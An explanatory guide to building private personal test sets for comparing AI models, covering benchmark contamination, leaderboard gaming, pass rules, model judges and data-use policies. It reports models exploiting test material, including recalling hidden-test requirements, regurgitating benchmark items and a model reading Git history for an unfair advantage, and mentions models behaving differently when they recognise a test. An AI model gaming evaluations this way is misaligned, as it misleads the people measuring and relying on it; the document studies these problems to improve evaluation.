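# Keeping a private personal test set to judge new AI models

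## What the advice is and why public scores are distrusted

A personal test set is a small collection of tasks that one person keeps to compare AI models for their own use. A historian might keep photographs of twelve old letters, each with a transcription she has checked by hand, and ask every new model to transcribe them all. Many heavy users of language models do something like this, mostly because they only partly trust the public scores.

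Those public scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models publicly. GSM8k, for example, is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021, and a model's score is the share of test problems on which its final number is right. A score can rise without the model getting better at anything else. One cause is contamination, which means that the model's training data contains test tasks, answers or close copies of them. This can happen when a developer's web crawler picks up a page of GSM8k problems with their solutions. Another cause is benchmark gaming, which means choosing training, model variants or reporting to raise a public score rather than to make the model more useful. For example, a developer might try ten versions of a model on a benchmark and publish only the best result. Benchmark gaming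 is informally called "benchmaxxing". According to *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?* (Heiner, 2026), the accusation usually arises when a model is released with impressive charts and people who try it find that it falls short of them.

The usual alternative to scores is vibe-testing, which means informally judging a model by trying your own prompts and reading the answers. For example, you might paste yesterday's awkward email into a new model and decide that the reply sounds better. Vibe-testing can reveal differences that scores miss. When Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026, their headline scores barely differed. According to RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture on how developers test models, people found the real differences through use. A personal test set makes this habit more disciplined by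 keeping the tasks the same from one model to the next.

### One's own tasks, and secret tasks

The usual advice is to test models on tasks from your own work and never publish those tasks. The two parts come from different people and have different justifications.

The best-known advocates of using one's own tasks do not ask for secrecy. In *My benchmark for large language models* (2024), the security researcher Nicholas Carlini presented nearly 100 tests drawn from his past conversations with models. They include turning a Python function into a faster C one and explaining deliberately unreadable JavaScript. Carlini complained that existing benchmarks resembled homework, while he wanted help with research code and odd programming projects. He put the whole collection on GitHub and wrote that he did not care whether a model had memorised an answer: "I just want the right answer."

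Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI at work, proposed keeping an "impossibility list" of things that AI "can definitely not do today but which it can almost do", such as creating a satisfying mystery for the reader to solve. The owner of the list tries the items again when a new model arrives. Simon Willison, a software developer, posted Mollick's passage about the list on his blog in July 2024.

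Willison often passes the tip on, crediting Mollick. In November 2025 he spent a weekend programming with a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, which did most of the work on a large set of changes. When the preview expired, he went back to the older Sonnet 4.5 and kept working at the same pace. In *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, Willison (2025) concluded that he had learned little from ordinary work about how the two models differed, and he repeated his advice to save tasks that models fail. He said nothing about keeping those tasks private, and his own most famous test, a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, is public.

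The argument for keeping tests secret comes mostly from people who build tests for general use. A 2026 event at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, promoted benchmarks that are never released, on the grounds that developers cannot train on tests they have never seen. OpenAI has called for more privately written tests for much the same reason.

Testing a model on one's own tasks makes the result more relevant, since a score on school arithmetic may have little to do with reading old handwriting. Keeping the tasks secret matters because a pass counts for less if the answer was in the training data. Carlini's indifference to memorisation makes sense for someone who will ask the same questions again, because a remembered answer is still right. But memorisation is more of a problem for someone who uses twelve letters to judge how well a model will read the thousand she has yet to read,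 since a model that has memorised the twelve may be no better at the rest.

### How contamination raises a score

Contamination can happen without anyone intending to cheat. Benchmark creators publish their tasks and answers so that others can check them, and people copy them into code repositories, papers and blog posts. Developers then collect text from the web to train new models. They often delete documents that share long runs of words with known benchmarks, but this filter can miss paraphrases and translations. A model is trained to predict the next piece of text, so each copy of a question followed by its answer makes the model a little more likely to produce that answer when given the question. If it does so on the benchmark, it gets the same credit as a model that worked the problem out.

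A model may remember only a hint about a test task. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects, with hidden tests that check whether a model's code change is correct. The tests for one task pass only if the code has a parameter called edit_only, which the task description does not explicitly require. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) quotes part of GPT-5.2's reasoning on this task, in which the model mentions that the software gained such a parameter around version 4.1 and that hidden tests will check the new behaviour. A better programmer who had never read the release notes could well have failed this task.

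Two experiments measured the effect of contamination by deliberately exposing models to test material. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) used 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible answers and no clue to the right one. One copy of a model was trained on the answers to half of the tasks and a second copy on the answers to the other half, so every task had both an exposed and an unexposed result. On tasks whose answers they had not seen, the copies scored about 25%, which is chance. Exposure added between 3.2 and 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. It still added between 2.8 and 10.3 points when the tasks were reworded or given an equivalent but different data layout, so rewording a leaked task does not eliminate the advantage.

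The size of those gains depends on how often the models saw each answer, which was dozens of times. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) tested the effect of repetition by training dozens of models from scratch with different numbers of copies of the test questions from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Scores rose with the number of copies, most sharply at around 100, and larger models gained more. Scores on a benchmark that hundreds of sites have reprinted are therefore at more risk of being inflated than scores on a task that leaked once.

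### How large the effect is in real models

Outsiders rarely see a developer's training data, but they can write new questions that match the old ones and see whether scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8k in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems without help from language models, and kept the set unpublished. They also checked how well the new problems matched the old ones. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. In a timed test, others solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old.

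Some models scored as much as 8% lower on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families showed a gap at almost every size. The leading models at the time showed hardly any gap. Zhang and colleagues suspected that strong models had learned enough arithmetic for leaked answers to make no difference, and noted that Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap. Even the models with large gaps could reason. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them.

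That result is from 2024 and used easy problems, and the most recent measurements are less reassuring. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports the scores of two current models on 89 coding tasks and on versions of the same tasks with changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Part of those drops could be because the changed tasks are harder, since the comparison had nothing like the GSM8k study's human solvers to rule that out. Kimi stayed ahead of DeepSeek on both versions, so a user choosing between the two would have made the same choice with either set of scores.

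The same paper also reports stronger evidence. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale but doesn't specify vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden tests check. In ordinary attempts at 63 tasks, an automatic judge found that the model stated a hidden rule on nine tasks, compared with one for its predecessor.

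The paper also examines four base models, which are models before the training that turns them into assistants. The researchers gave each model a benchmark question and let it keep writing after its answer. Some then wrote out further questions from the same benchmark, word for word, with the correct answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a well-known coding benchmark, in one case copying a spelling mistake from the original. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting as wrong every question it had reproduced.

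| Base model | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 78.0 | 76.5 |

The model in first place drops to last. The right-hand column is a harsh correction, because a model could probably have solved some of the leaked questions anyway, so ERNIE's fair score presumably lies between the two figures. But two of the four models lose less than two points. Contamination varies widely between developers, which makes it worse for anyone comparing models, because uniform inflation would not change the ranking.

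### When the benchmark itself is broken

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 because of contamination and faulty problems. It had found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original human fix or the exact text of the task for some problems. It had also audited 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model often failed, and found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them, most often tests that rejected correct solutions.

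That share comes to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. A model that solved every other problem and none of the faulty ones would score roughly 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left almost no room for legitimate improvement. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI judged almost impossible, one of the first signs that it had been exposed to the material before.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place. Later in the year OpenAI audited that one too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that around 30% of the tasks were broken. In October another group released *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired set of 642 tasks on which 23 engineers had spent 404 hours. The paper itself describes the benchmark as near saturation for the leading models, which means that nearly all of them pass and the score no longer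 separates them.

### Picking the best of many variants

A developer can also raise a score without any training on the test. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into ratings. Because the number of votes is limited, every rating has some error. Suppose a developer enters 27 variants of equal quality and the typical error is 10 points. On average, the luckiest variant will be rated about 20 points above its true level. If the developer publishes that one and withdraws the others, the public will see a gain that is due only to chance.

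*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million Arena votes and found that Meta had tested 27 private model variants before releasing Llama 4. Arena did not require developers to publish the results of such tests. Some of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they acknowledge this.

Arena disputed much of the paper. It replied that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. It also rejected the suggestion that private testing could add 100 points or more, which came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of error. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink to nothing as new votes came in. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the rating as provisional until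 2,000 new votes had arrived.

Arena is right that fresh votes gradually remove the part of the gain that is luck, but they don't correct a rating that belongs to a different model. Meta advertised a rating of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick. As a reader pointed out in the comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, that figure came from an experimental version tuned for chat, which Meta had not released, so anyone who downloaded Maverick because of the rating got a different model.

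Two more of the disputed figures are easier to settle than the exchange suggests. Singh and colleagues reported that training on Arena data could improve results by up to 112%. This is the relative increase in a win rate that rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on a separate, fixed set of 500 prompts, with another AI model as judge, so Arena reasonably objects that the figure does not describe its leaderboard. Arena also accused the paper of understating the share of open models, which the paper put at under 9% and Arena at 40.9%. But the lower figure covers only fully open-source models. The paper attributes another 29.7% to models whose weights alone are public, for a total of 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

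### Whether unpublished tests tell a different story

If public scores mostly reflected recall and gaming, unpublished tests should show much less progress. In early 2025, a co-founder of a start-up that used language models to find software security holes reported this pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had greatly improved results on the company's internal tests in 2024. Since then, two later versions of Sonnet had brought small improvements and no other new model had made a significant difference, though published scores kept rising. Founders in other industries had reported the same thing. The co-founder thought that model developers might be cheating, at least in part, but also that most benchmarks consist of short, self-contained puzzles, unlike the work of navigating a large codebase.

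Kagi, which sells a subscription search engine, supplied a counterexample. It ranks models with its own questions, which it says are not online. One asks what HIGB becomes if HEART becomes JRSTY on a keyboard. In February 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 led Kagi's table of models without extended reasoning at 69%, ahead of Gemini 2.0 Pro at 61% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 53%, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet further down. Public benchmarks gave much the same order. The lower places mean little, because the scores are consistent with a test of about 62 questions, on which a single answer would separate some neighbouring models. Still, newer models clearly beat older ones on questions they are unlikely to have seen.

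The two tests probably disagreed because they used different kinds of task. Kagi's questions are short puzzles, like most public benchmarks, while the start-up's tasks were long and messy. Secrecy cannot explain the disagreement, since both tests were unpublished. The start-up may also have got its result because model developers put less effort into security than into general programming, or because its harness (the software around a model that gives it tools, files and instructions) suited the older models better. The founder published no scores that would help to decide between these explanations.

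The stall did not last. When the founder was asked again after Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, he said things were "completely different" and the latest models were finding remarkable vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used cURL project, had been receiving floods of worthless AI-written security reports. In April 2026 he said the flood now consisted of real reports, "many of them really good" (reposted by Willison, 2026). In July, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported that testing companies had to build harder security benchmarks to keep up.

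Progress like this makes private tasks too easy, as well as public ones. Willison once had a collection of problems that the best models couldn't quite solve. By November 2025, he wrote, they had "fallen one-by-one", and he had hardly anything left to try on a new release.

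## Choosing tasks and deciding what counts as a good answer

The easiest way to build a personal test set is to collect it during ordinary work. When a model gets something wrong, the user saves the request, the files that went with it, and a note of which model failed and when. Before any new model tries the task, the user writes a pass rule, a short statement of what an answer must contain to pass. Each new model then gets the same request and files, and the user judges its answer by the same rule.

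The exact wording of a prompt is worth saving because a small change can make it a different task. *Personal evaluation of LLMs, through chess* describes a strong amateur's games against the major models. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini-high had played terribly in casual games but did well in the later test. The player suspected that they did worse in the casual games because only those games had included a request to play "blindfolded".

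### Where to find tasks

*You should have private evals* recommends testing models on a subject that the user knows well, cares about and finds hard. Someone who knows the subject can recognise a confident wrong answer. A user who cares about it is more likely to keep reading answers carefully as new models come out. If the subject is hard, models will probably keep making mistakes in it for a while.

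The programmer Edward Yang, who blogs as ezyang, describes a stricter rule in *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark* (2025). He adds a task only if a leading model has failed it, which gives him tasks that looked easy enough for a model but weren't. For example, he wanted to turn recordings of terminal sessions into plain text, but the only existing program turned them into animated images. He asked a model to adapt that program, and the new version didn't quite group frames the way the original did. When he explained the grouping, the model got it right. He left the explanation out of his test because he thought a good model shouldn't need it.

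However, a test set made only of one model's failures is unfair to that model. Suppose a researcher uses model A every day, A and model B each get 70% of her requests right, and their mistakes are unrelated. If she saves only A's failures, B will pass about 70% of them, and A will look far worse even though the two are equally good. Running A again will correct only for the failures that were due to chance. She can reduce this bias by saving failures from several models and adding some tasks picked at random from last month's work.

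Ordinary tasks can also show that a cheaper model is good enough. The media company Every (2026) is building a personal test set for each employee from the corrections they already give to AI. Its head of evaluations, Mike Taylor, ran his own set and concluded that a smaller model could handle much of his daily work. He might not have learned this from a set of his hardest requests.

### What each type of task can miss

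A one-shot question has one request and one answer, such as "rewrite this function in C". It is quick to run and usually quick to grade, but it is a poor measure of how well a model handles long tasks. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) reports that Qodo, a code-review start-up, was unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 at first because Qodo's one-shot coding tests didn't capture the model's gains on longer tasks.

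Trick questions are one-shot questions with a catch. A commenter on Yang's post used to ask chatbots to make 24 from the numbers 5, 5, 5 and 1, and reported that none succeeded until OpenAI's o1. The solution, 5 × (5 − 1 ÷ 5), is hard to find because it involves a fraction. Questions like this are fun and have clear answers. But a model that has learned the trick will pass from then on, and passing is very weak evidence that it can find a mistake in a contract.

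For work on an existing project, Yang suggests saving the code as it was at the time of the request. Programmers usually keep their code in Git, which stores a snapshot, called a commit, each time they record a change. Yang notes the commit, then later restores it and lets a new model attempt the same change. He also recommends saving a list of the exact versions of other software the code needs, since otherwise it may no longer run. Someone who doesn't program can do much the same by copying a whole folder of documents.

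A restored project can give away the answer if it still contains later commits, which may include the user's own solution. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by looking through the Git history from earlier attempts. It is safer to start every attempt from a fresh copy with no later history. Even a fresh copy may lack things that shaped the real work, such as access to a database or the user's replies to questions. The programmer Armin Ronacher, whom Willison quotes, called testing the hardest problem in building agents (models that use tools over many steps), partly because a separate test system would need so much of this material.

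Yang also considers the lighter option of saving only the conversation up to the point where the model went wrong. This works for catching recurring bad habits, such as writing code that hides errors. But the new model has to continue from another model's decisions, so the test can't show whether it would have started differently, for example by opening different files.

Some important tasks have no agreed answer. In *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, from his newsletter One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick describes a pitch he wrote for GuacaDrone, a company that would deliver guacamole by drone. He asked each model to rate the idea's viability from 1 to 10, and repeated the question ten times because answers vary. Each model's ratings were fairly consistent, but ratings differed widely between models. Grok and Microsoft Copilot rated the idea highly, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 rated it lower, and Mollick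 would have given it 2 or less. He points out that an adviser who rates every idea three or four points too high will keep steering a company in the wrong direction.

The experiment shows that models differ consistently in judgement, but not which model judges best. A model that gave every business idea a 2 would agree with Mollick about GuacaDrone but be useless as an adviser. A user who wants to test judgement should therefore include some good ideas, preferably old ones whose outcomes are known but obscure.

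### Writing the pass rule

Anthropic's guide proposes that two experts, working separately, should reach the same verdict on whether an answer to a task passes. A request to "improve this abstract" doesn't meet this standard, but a request to cut the abstract to 150 words while keeping four listed findings comes much closer. A commenter on the chess post writes the true-or-false check first and shrinks the task until it "breaks cleanly".

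Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on testing AI products, argue against writing a detailed rubric (a list of grading criteria) too early. In *AI Evals*, they warn that reviewers with a checklist may overlook problems that aren't on it. They also expect people's standards to change as they read answers, which researchers call criteria drift. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) found that developers refined their criteria as they worked through a model's output.

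But reading answers first can also make standards worse. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports that some themes became less prominent in people's criteria after they saw outputs. At that stage, non-experts' criteria stressed clarity, format and tone more than technical correctness. Someone comparing two models could easily end up with a rule that favors the more appealing answer.

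The two pieces of advice are compatible if the user develops the grading rule on old answers and then uses it to judge new ones. A task saved from real work comes with at least one bad answer, and Yang uses whatever showed him that the answer was bad as the test. The user can try the rule on a few more answers from older models, revise it, and then leave it alone while testing the new ones. If a new answer still exposes a fault in the rule, the fair remedy is to change the rule and regrade every model's answer.

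Regrading old answers after correcting a check is easy if the user has kept them. Willison (2026) built this into smevals, a small tool for running personal tests. In smevals, a task is one challenge, and a config is a model together with its settings, instructions and harness. A run records what happened when one config attempted one task. A grader applies a series of checks to the run and produces a grade. Running and grading are separate commands, so the user can grade old runs again without paying for new ones. Willison's demonstration prompts models for haikus and checks whether each reply has exactly three non-empty lines. Any text with three non-empty lines would pass, so a user who cares about poetry would have to add other checks.

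Husain and Shankar recommend grading answers as pass or fail rather than on a scale of 1 to 5, because people disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4 and tend to choose middle scores to avoid deciding. When an answer can be partly right, they suggest splitting the rule into several yes-or-no checks. For example, a summary checked for five expected facts might pass four of the checks.

### Choosing a grader

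A program can check answers quickly and consistently, but it can also repeat the same mistake every time. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. An Anthropic researcher then found several faults, including a check that rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991. After the faults were fixed, and with a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. To catch such errors, Anthropic advises writing a reference solution for each task and confirming that it passes the check. It's also better to check the result than the steps, since a model may solve the task in a valid way that the user didn't think of.

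Another model can grade answers that a simple program can't, and with a good rubric it often agrees with experts. In *LexRubric* (2026), three legal experts and a model judge graded answers to legal questions using the same criteria, and the judge matched an expert on 79% of items. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.589, where 1 is perfect agreement. Those two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 50% agreement, so 79% is good but leaves a lot of disagreement.

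Model judges agree less with people when the criteria are matters of taste. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five model judges with three people on the same answers. For answer quality, agreement between the models and the people was 88% as high as agreement among the people. For two more subjective criteria, it was 58% and 66% as high.

Model judges also tend to favour their own writing, according to research summarised in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026). The order and length of the answers can affect the verdict too. Using a judge from a third company removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the more accurate ones made similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A judge may therefore accept a wrong answer because it would have made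 the same mistake.

The simplest way to grade a personal test set is usually to read the answers. Husain and Shankar recommend labelling 100 to 200 examples by hand for each type of failure before trusting a model to judge answers. Twenty tasks run on three models produce only 60 answers, so checking the judge would take longer than grading the answers by hand. Model judges make more sense for someone who runs hundreds of tasks, or who wants a second opinion on a few hard cases.

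The user's own reading has faults too, since it is easy to give a fluent answer too much credit and standards slip late in the evening. A written rule helps with both. But sometimes the rule will favour one model while careful reading clearly favours the other. In a passage that Willison (2025) posted, the AI researcher Andrew Ng treats this as a sign of an error in the test, which its owner should correct. That is sound advice when the user can point to what the rule missed. Otherwise, it can become an excuse to adjust the test until the user's favourite model wins.

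### How much personal preferences change the result

In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied how people vibe-test models and then tried to automate the process. They surveyed 51 volunteers from social media, nearly all of them technical and most of them daily users of AI. 82% had vibe-tested a model, and 86% had used one that felt significantly different from its benchmark scores. When asked how they judged answers, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with their way of working. People who answer a survey about testing models are probably more interested in it than most, so we can't use these figures to estimate how common vibe-testing is among users in general.

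For the experiment, the researchers invented four users: a beginner student, an intermediate learner, an AI researcher and an advanced developer. Each had a short description and a list of preferences. For example, the beginner wanted clear, well-explained code, while the advanced developer wanted efficient solutions and little guidance. A model then rewrote short programming problems as each user might have asked them. As a control, the researchers made neutral rewrites that changed the wording without adding anything about the user.

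Two models answered each problem. If only one solved it, that model won. Otherwise, model judges compared the two answers based on that user's preferences. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller open model from the same company, on one set of 100 problems.

| Invented user | Original prompt | Personalised prompt | Neutral rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner student | 3% | 77% | 6% |
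| Intermediate learner | 1% | 55% | 2% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 43% | 10% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 58% | 93% |

In the first column, all four users had the same prompts, but GPT-5.1 won 3% of the time for the beginner and 91% for the advanced developer. Nearly all of that difference must come from what the judges were told to value. Correctness can't have mattered much, because if only one model had solved a problem, it would have won for every user. Itzhak and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 tended to give brief solutions, while GPT-OSS-20B explained things at length like a tutor.

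With personalised prompts, GPT-5.1's results improved greatly on the beginner's problems and worsened on the advanced developer's. Both models probably adapted when the prompt made clear what the user wanted, which left less difference in style to judge. The neutral rewrites changed the results little, so rewording alone doesn't explain the shift. Results for other pairs of models were mixed. GPT-5.1 rose from 9% to 94% against the older GPT-4o for the beginner, but a comparison of two Qwen models stayed at 54%.

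The judges are a large caveat to these numbers. The standard panel was GPT-5.1, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-14B, so two of the three judges were grading their own answers. A constant preference for one model couldn't produce a swing from 3% to 77%, but the judges may have been more impressed than a person would be by answers that echoed the user's stated wishes. Six graduate students checked 32 comparisons, only eight of which used personalised prompts. They agreed with the judges 89% of the time on the original prompts, but the results on the personalised ones were inconclusive. None of the comparisons they checked involved the pair of models in the table.

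Someone who normally tells a model to be brief or to explain each step should include that instruction in the test prompts. Otherwise the test will partly measure the model's default style, which a one-sentence instruction could change.

### An invented set of 20 tasks

Suppose an alignment researcher, who studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend, wants to choose a model for her work. She has 20 tasks, each with a reference answer. Seven use code from her experiments, seven use papers she knows well, and six use arguments from her field. Three of the tasks might look like this.

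In the first, the model gets a Python script and its data. The script trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, to detect when that model is lying. The data contains five rewordings of every question, and her original script kept all five together in either the training or the test data. She has planted a bug that splits them at random, so the test data now contains rewordings of questions the probe was trained on. She asks the model to find and fix anything that makes the reported accuracy misleading. To pass, it must identify the split as the problem and return a working script that puts no question in both the training and test data. A short program checks the split, and she reads the explanation.

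For the second task, she supplies a paper and a summary of it in ten numbered statements. Nine are true, and she has changed the other to attribute a result to the larger of two models when the paper reports it for the smaller one. The model being tested must find any false statements. It passes if it picks out the altered statement, cites the passage that contradicts it and doesn't call any true statement false.

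The third task is to criticise an argument: "The model told no lies in 1,000 test conversations. We can therefore be 95% confident that it will lie in fewer than 0.3% of conversations with users." The arithmetic is right, but the argument assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of real ones. They may not be, especially if the model can recognise a test and behave differently. To pass, an answer must identify this assumption and give a specific reason why it could be false. An answer that only asks for a larger sample, or says that the arithmetic is wrong, fails.

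She also includes the original script, without the bug, as a separate task for which the right answer is that the split is sound. Anthropic recommends such pairs because a test that only rewards finding problems will favour a model that reports problems even where there are none.

### Replacing tasks that have become too easy

As models improve, they will gradually saturate any set like this, as they did Willison's hard tasks. Only tasks that one model passes and the other fails help the user judge which of the two is better.

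A user can sometimes make an old task harder instead of finding a new one. Yang planned to remove the original program's source code from his terminal-recording task if models began to pass it. Mollick used to ask image and video models for an otter on a plane. When that became too easy, he asked for 1960s documentary footage of a band's last concert before an "incident with the swarm of otters". Our researcher could plant a subtler bug, or hide the false statement in a summary of three papers instead of one. Each changed task needs a new name in her records because earlier results no longer apply to it.

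She might aim for about five tasks that every current model passes, ten that her usual model sometimes fails, and five that no model has passed yet. The middle group will be the most useful for choosing between models now, and the hardest five will replace those tasks as models improve. Before calling a task too hard for current models, she should check that it can be done. Anthropic warns that when a leading model fails every one of many attempts, the task is more often broken than too hard for the model.

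The easy tasks catch regressions, where a new model fails at something the old one did reliably. For example, a new version might write better code but start ignoring a request to leave the rest of a file alone. Anthropic moves tasks from its hard tests to its regression tests once models pass them consistently. Since a model should nearly always pass these tasks, even one failure is a reason to run the task again and read the answer.

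## Keeping the tasks out of training data

Every test gives a copy of the task to whoever runs the model. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the SAT, an American university entrance exam. The SAT's organisers also keep their questions secret, but students remember little of the exam, whereas an AI company can log every word. Users can avoid the problem by running a model on their own computer. Otherwise, they have to stop the company from training on its copy.

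The answer needs more protection than the question. A prompt by itself gives the company running the model only the question and the model's own attempt, which may be wrong. Users usually reveal the right answer by correcting the model in the same chat or by giving the reference answer to another model for grading. Doing this once is probably less harmful than posting the task and its answer on a page that other sites copy.

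### Chat accounts and developer accounts

Most people try a new model in a chat app, using a personal account. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (updated March 13, 2026) sets out the rules on data use for ChatGPT, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* for Claude, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (June 29, 2026) for Gemini. Different terms apply to the API, which programs use to send requests to a model. Google's API terms are in the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, effective March 23, 2026.

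| Company | Personal chats | API requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May train on them unless the user opts out | No training unless the account owner opts in |
| Anthropic | May train on them if the user allows it | No training unless the user opts in or sends feedback |
| Google | May train on them while a setting called Keep Activity is on | May train on free requests but not paid ones |

OpenAI's opt-out applies only to new conversations, so it covers every test only if the user opts out before the first one. Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows training. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* confirms that users could still choose whether to allow training under the policy that took effect on July 8, 2026. Even if a user refuses, Anthropic may use conversations flagged for safety review to train the models it uses to enforce its rules. This could affect an alignment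 researcher whose tasks involve deceptive AI systems.

With Keep Activity on, Google's human reviewers read some chats, and Google keeps the reviewed chats for up to three years even if the user deletes them. Turning the setting off cuts Gemini's access to Google Workspace, including Gmail and Google Docs, and Google can still make anonymised data from chats to improve its services.

All three companies also offer temporary or incognito chats, which they don't normally use to train their models. These chats are the simplest precaution for someone with a few tasks. The main drawback in ChatGPT is that they don't appear in the history, so the user has to copy each answer before closing the window.

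The API is safer for regular testing, but the user pays for each request and has to do without the chat app's tools. Google's free API requests are an exception, because Google may train on them and human reviewers may read them. The same is true of AI Studio, Google's website for trying models, when the account has no billing set up. Users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK get the protection of the paid terms even when they pay nothing.

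OpenAI rewards some API customers for giving up this protection. According to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, a customer who shares evaluation data gets up to seven free test runs a week. Some customers who share their ordinary requests also get free use of the models. OpenAI uses the shared data to guide future training and evaluation. Seven free runs a week would be plenty for someone with 20 tasks, but she would be giving OpenAI her whole test set, perhaps including the reference answers.

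### Feedback buttons

Clicking a feedback button can undo these precautions, and someone judging answers will be tempted to do it. When a user clicks Claude's thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. According to Anthropic's page for commercial products, the same rule applies to business customers, although owners of Team and Enterprise plans can switch the buttons off.

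Google's rule is broader. If Keep Activity is off and the user sends feedback, Google also collects the last 24 hours of chats, including uploaded files, and may use them to improve its models. Sending feedback within a day of running the test set could therefore give Google every task in it.

Recording verdicts in private notes is safer. The developer then doesn't hear about a model's mistake, but a user who wants to report it can reproduce it with a different example in a new account or on another day.

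### Comparison sites, intermediaries and shared files

Arena is a poor place to run private tasks. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site shares conversations with model developers and in public research datasets, after removing information that identifies the user. It collects prompts even when users choose the models themselves and their votes don't count. Under Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement*, last updated on March 10, 2026, the companies that supply the models may use this material to improve their products and may not have to keep it confidential.

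Developers have trained on Arena chats. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) gives Google's Gemma models as an example. Someone who avoids Arena loses free access to many models and a convenient way to compare answers blind. She can still use it for questions that she doesn't need to keep private.

Intermediary services let a user reach many companies' models through one account. One of them, OpenRouter, warns that some of the companies to which it forwards requests may train on prompts. Users can exclude those companies, though this leaves fewer suppliers to choose from. Paid and free models have separate settings, so users should check both. OpenRouter doesn't normally store prompts itself, but it offers a 1% discount, or 20 cents on a $20 test, to users who let it use their prompts.

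Tasks can also leak through public posts. OpenAI says in its European privacy policy that it uses publicly available information from the internet to develop its models. People who complain that a model failed a question usually quote it, and readers may then reply with the answer. The owner can instead post the result with only a general description of the question, but then readers won't be able to point out if the question was faulty.

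A public code repository is as exposed as a blog post. A private repository or a local folder is better, but colleagues then need permission to see the tasks. Coding agents are another risk, because they read files and send the contents to the company that runs the model. Anthropic's consumer terms cover sessions in its coding agent, Claude Code, as well as ordinary chats. The reference answers should therefore be in a separate folder that the agent can't open, which also prevents it from finding them during the test.

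### When developers train on the same type of task

Secrecy doesn't stop a developer from training on similar tasks. Suppose a company trains a model on a large collection of eighteenth-century English letters. The model will probably do well on the historian's twelve unpublished letters, even though nobody leaked them. If the thousand letters she has yet to read are similar, the result is a good guide to how well the model will read them. But if she next wants to read Dutch account books, the result may overstate how well the model will do.

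Willison tests each new model by asking it to "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". SVG describes a picture in text, as a list of shapes and positions, so a language model can draw by writing code. Readers often ask Willison how he knows that developers aren't training their models for this test.

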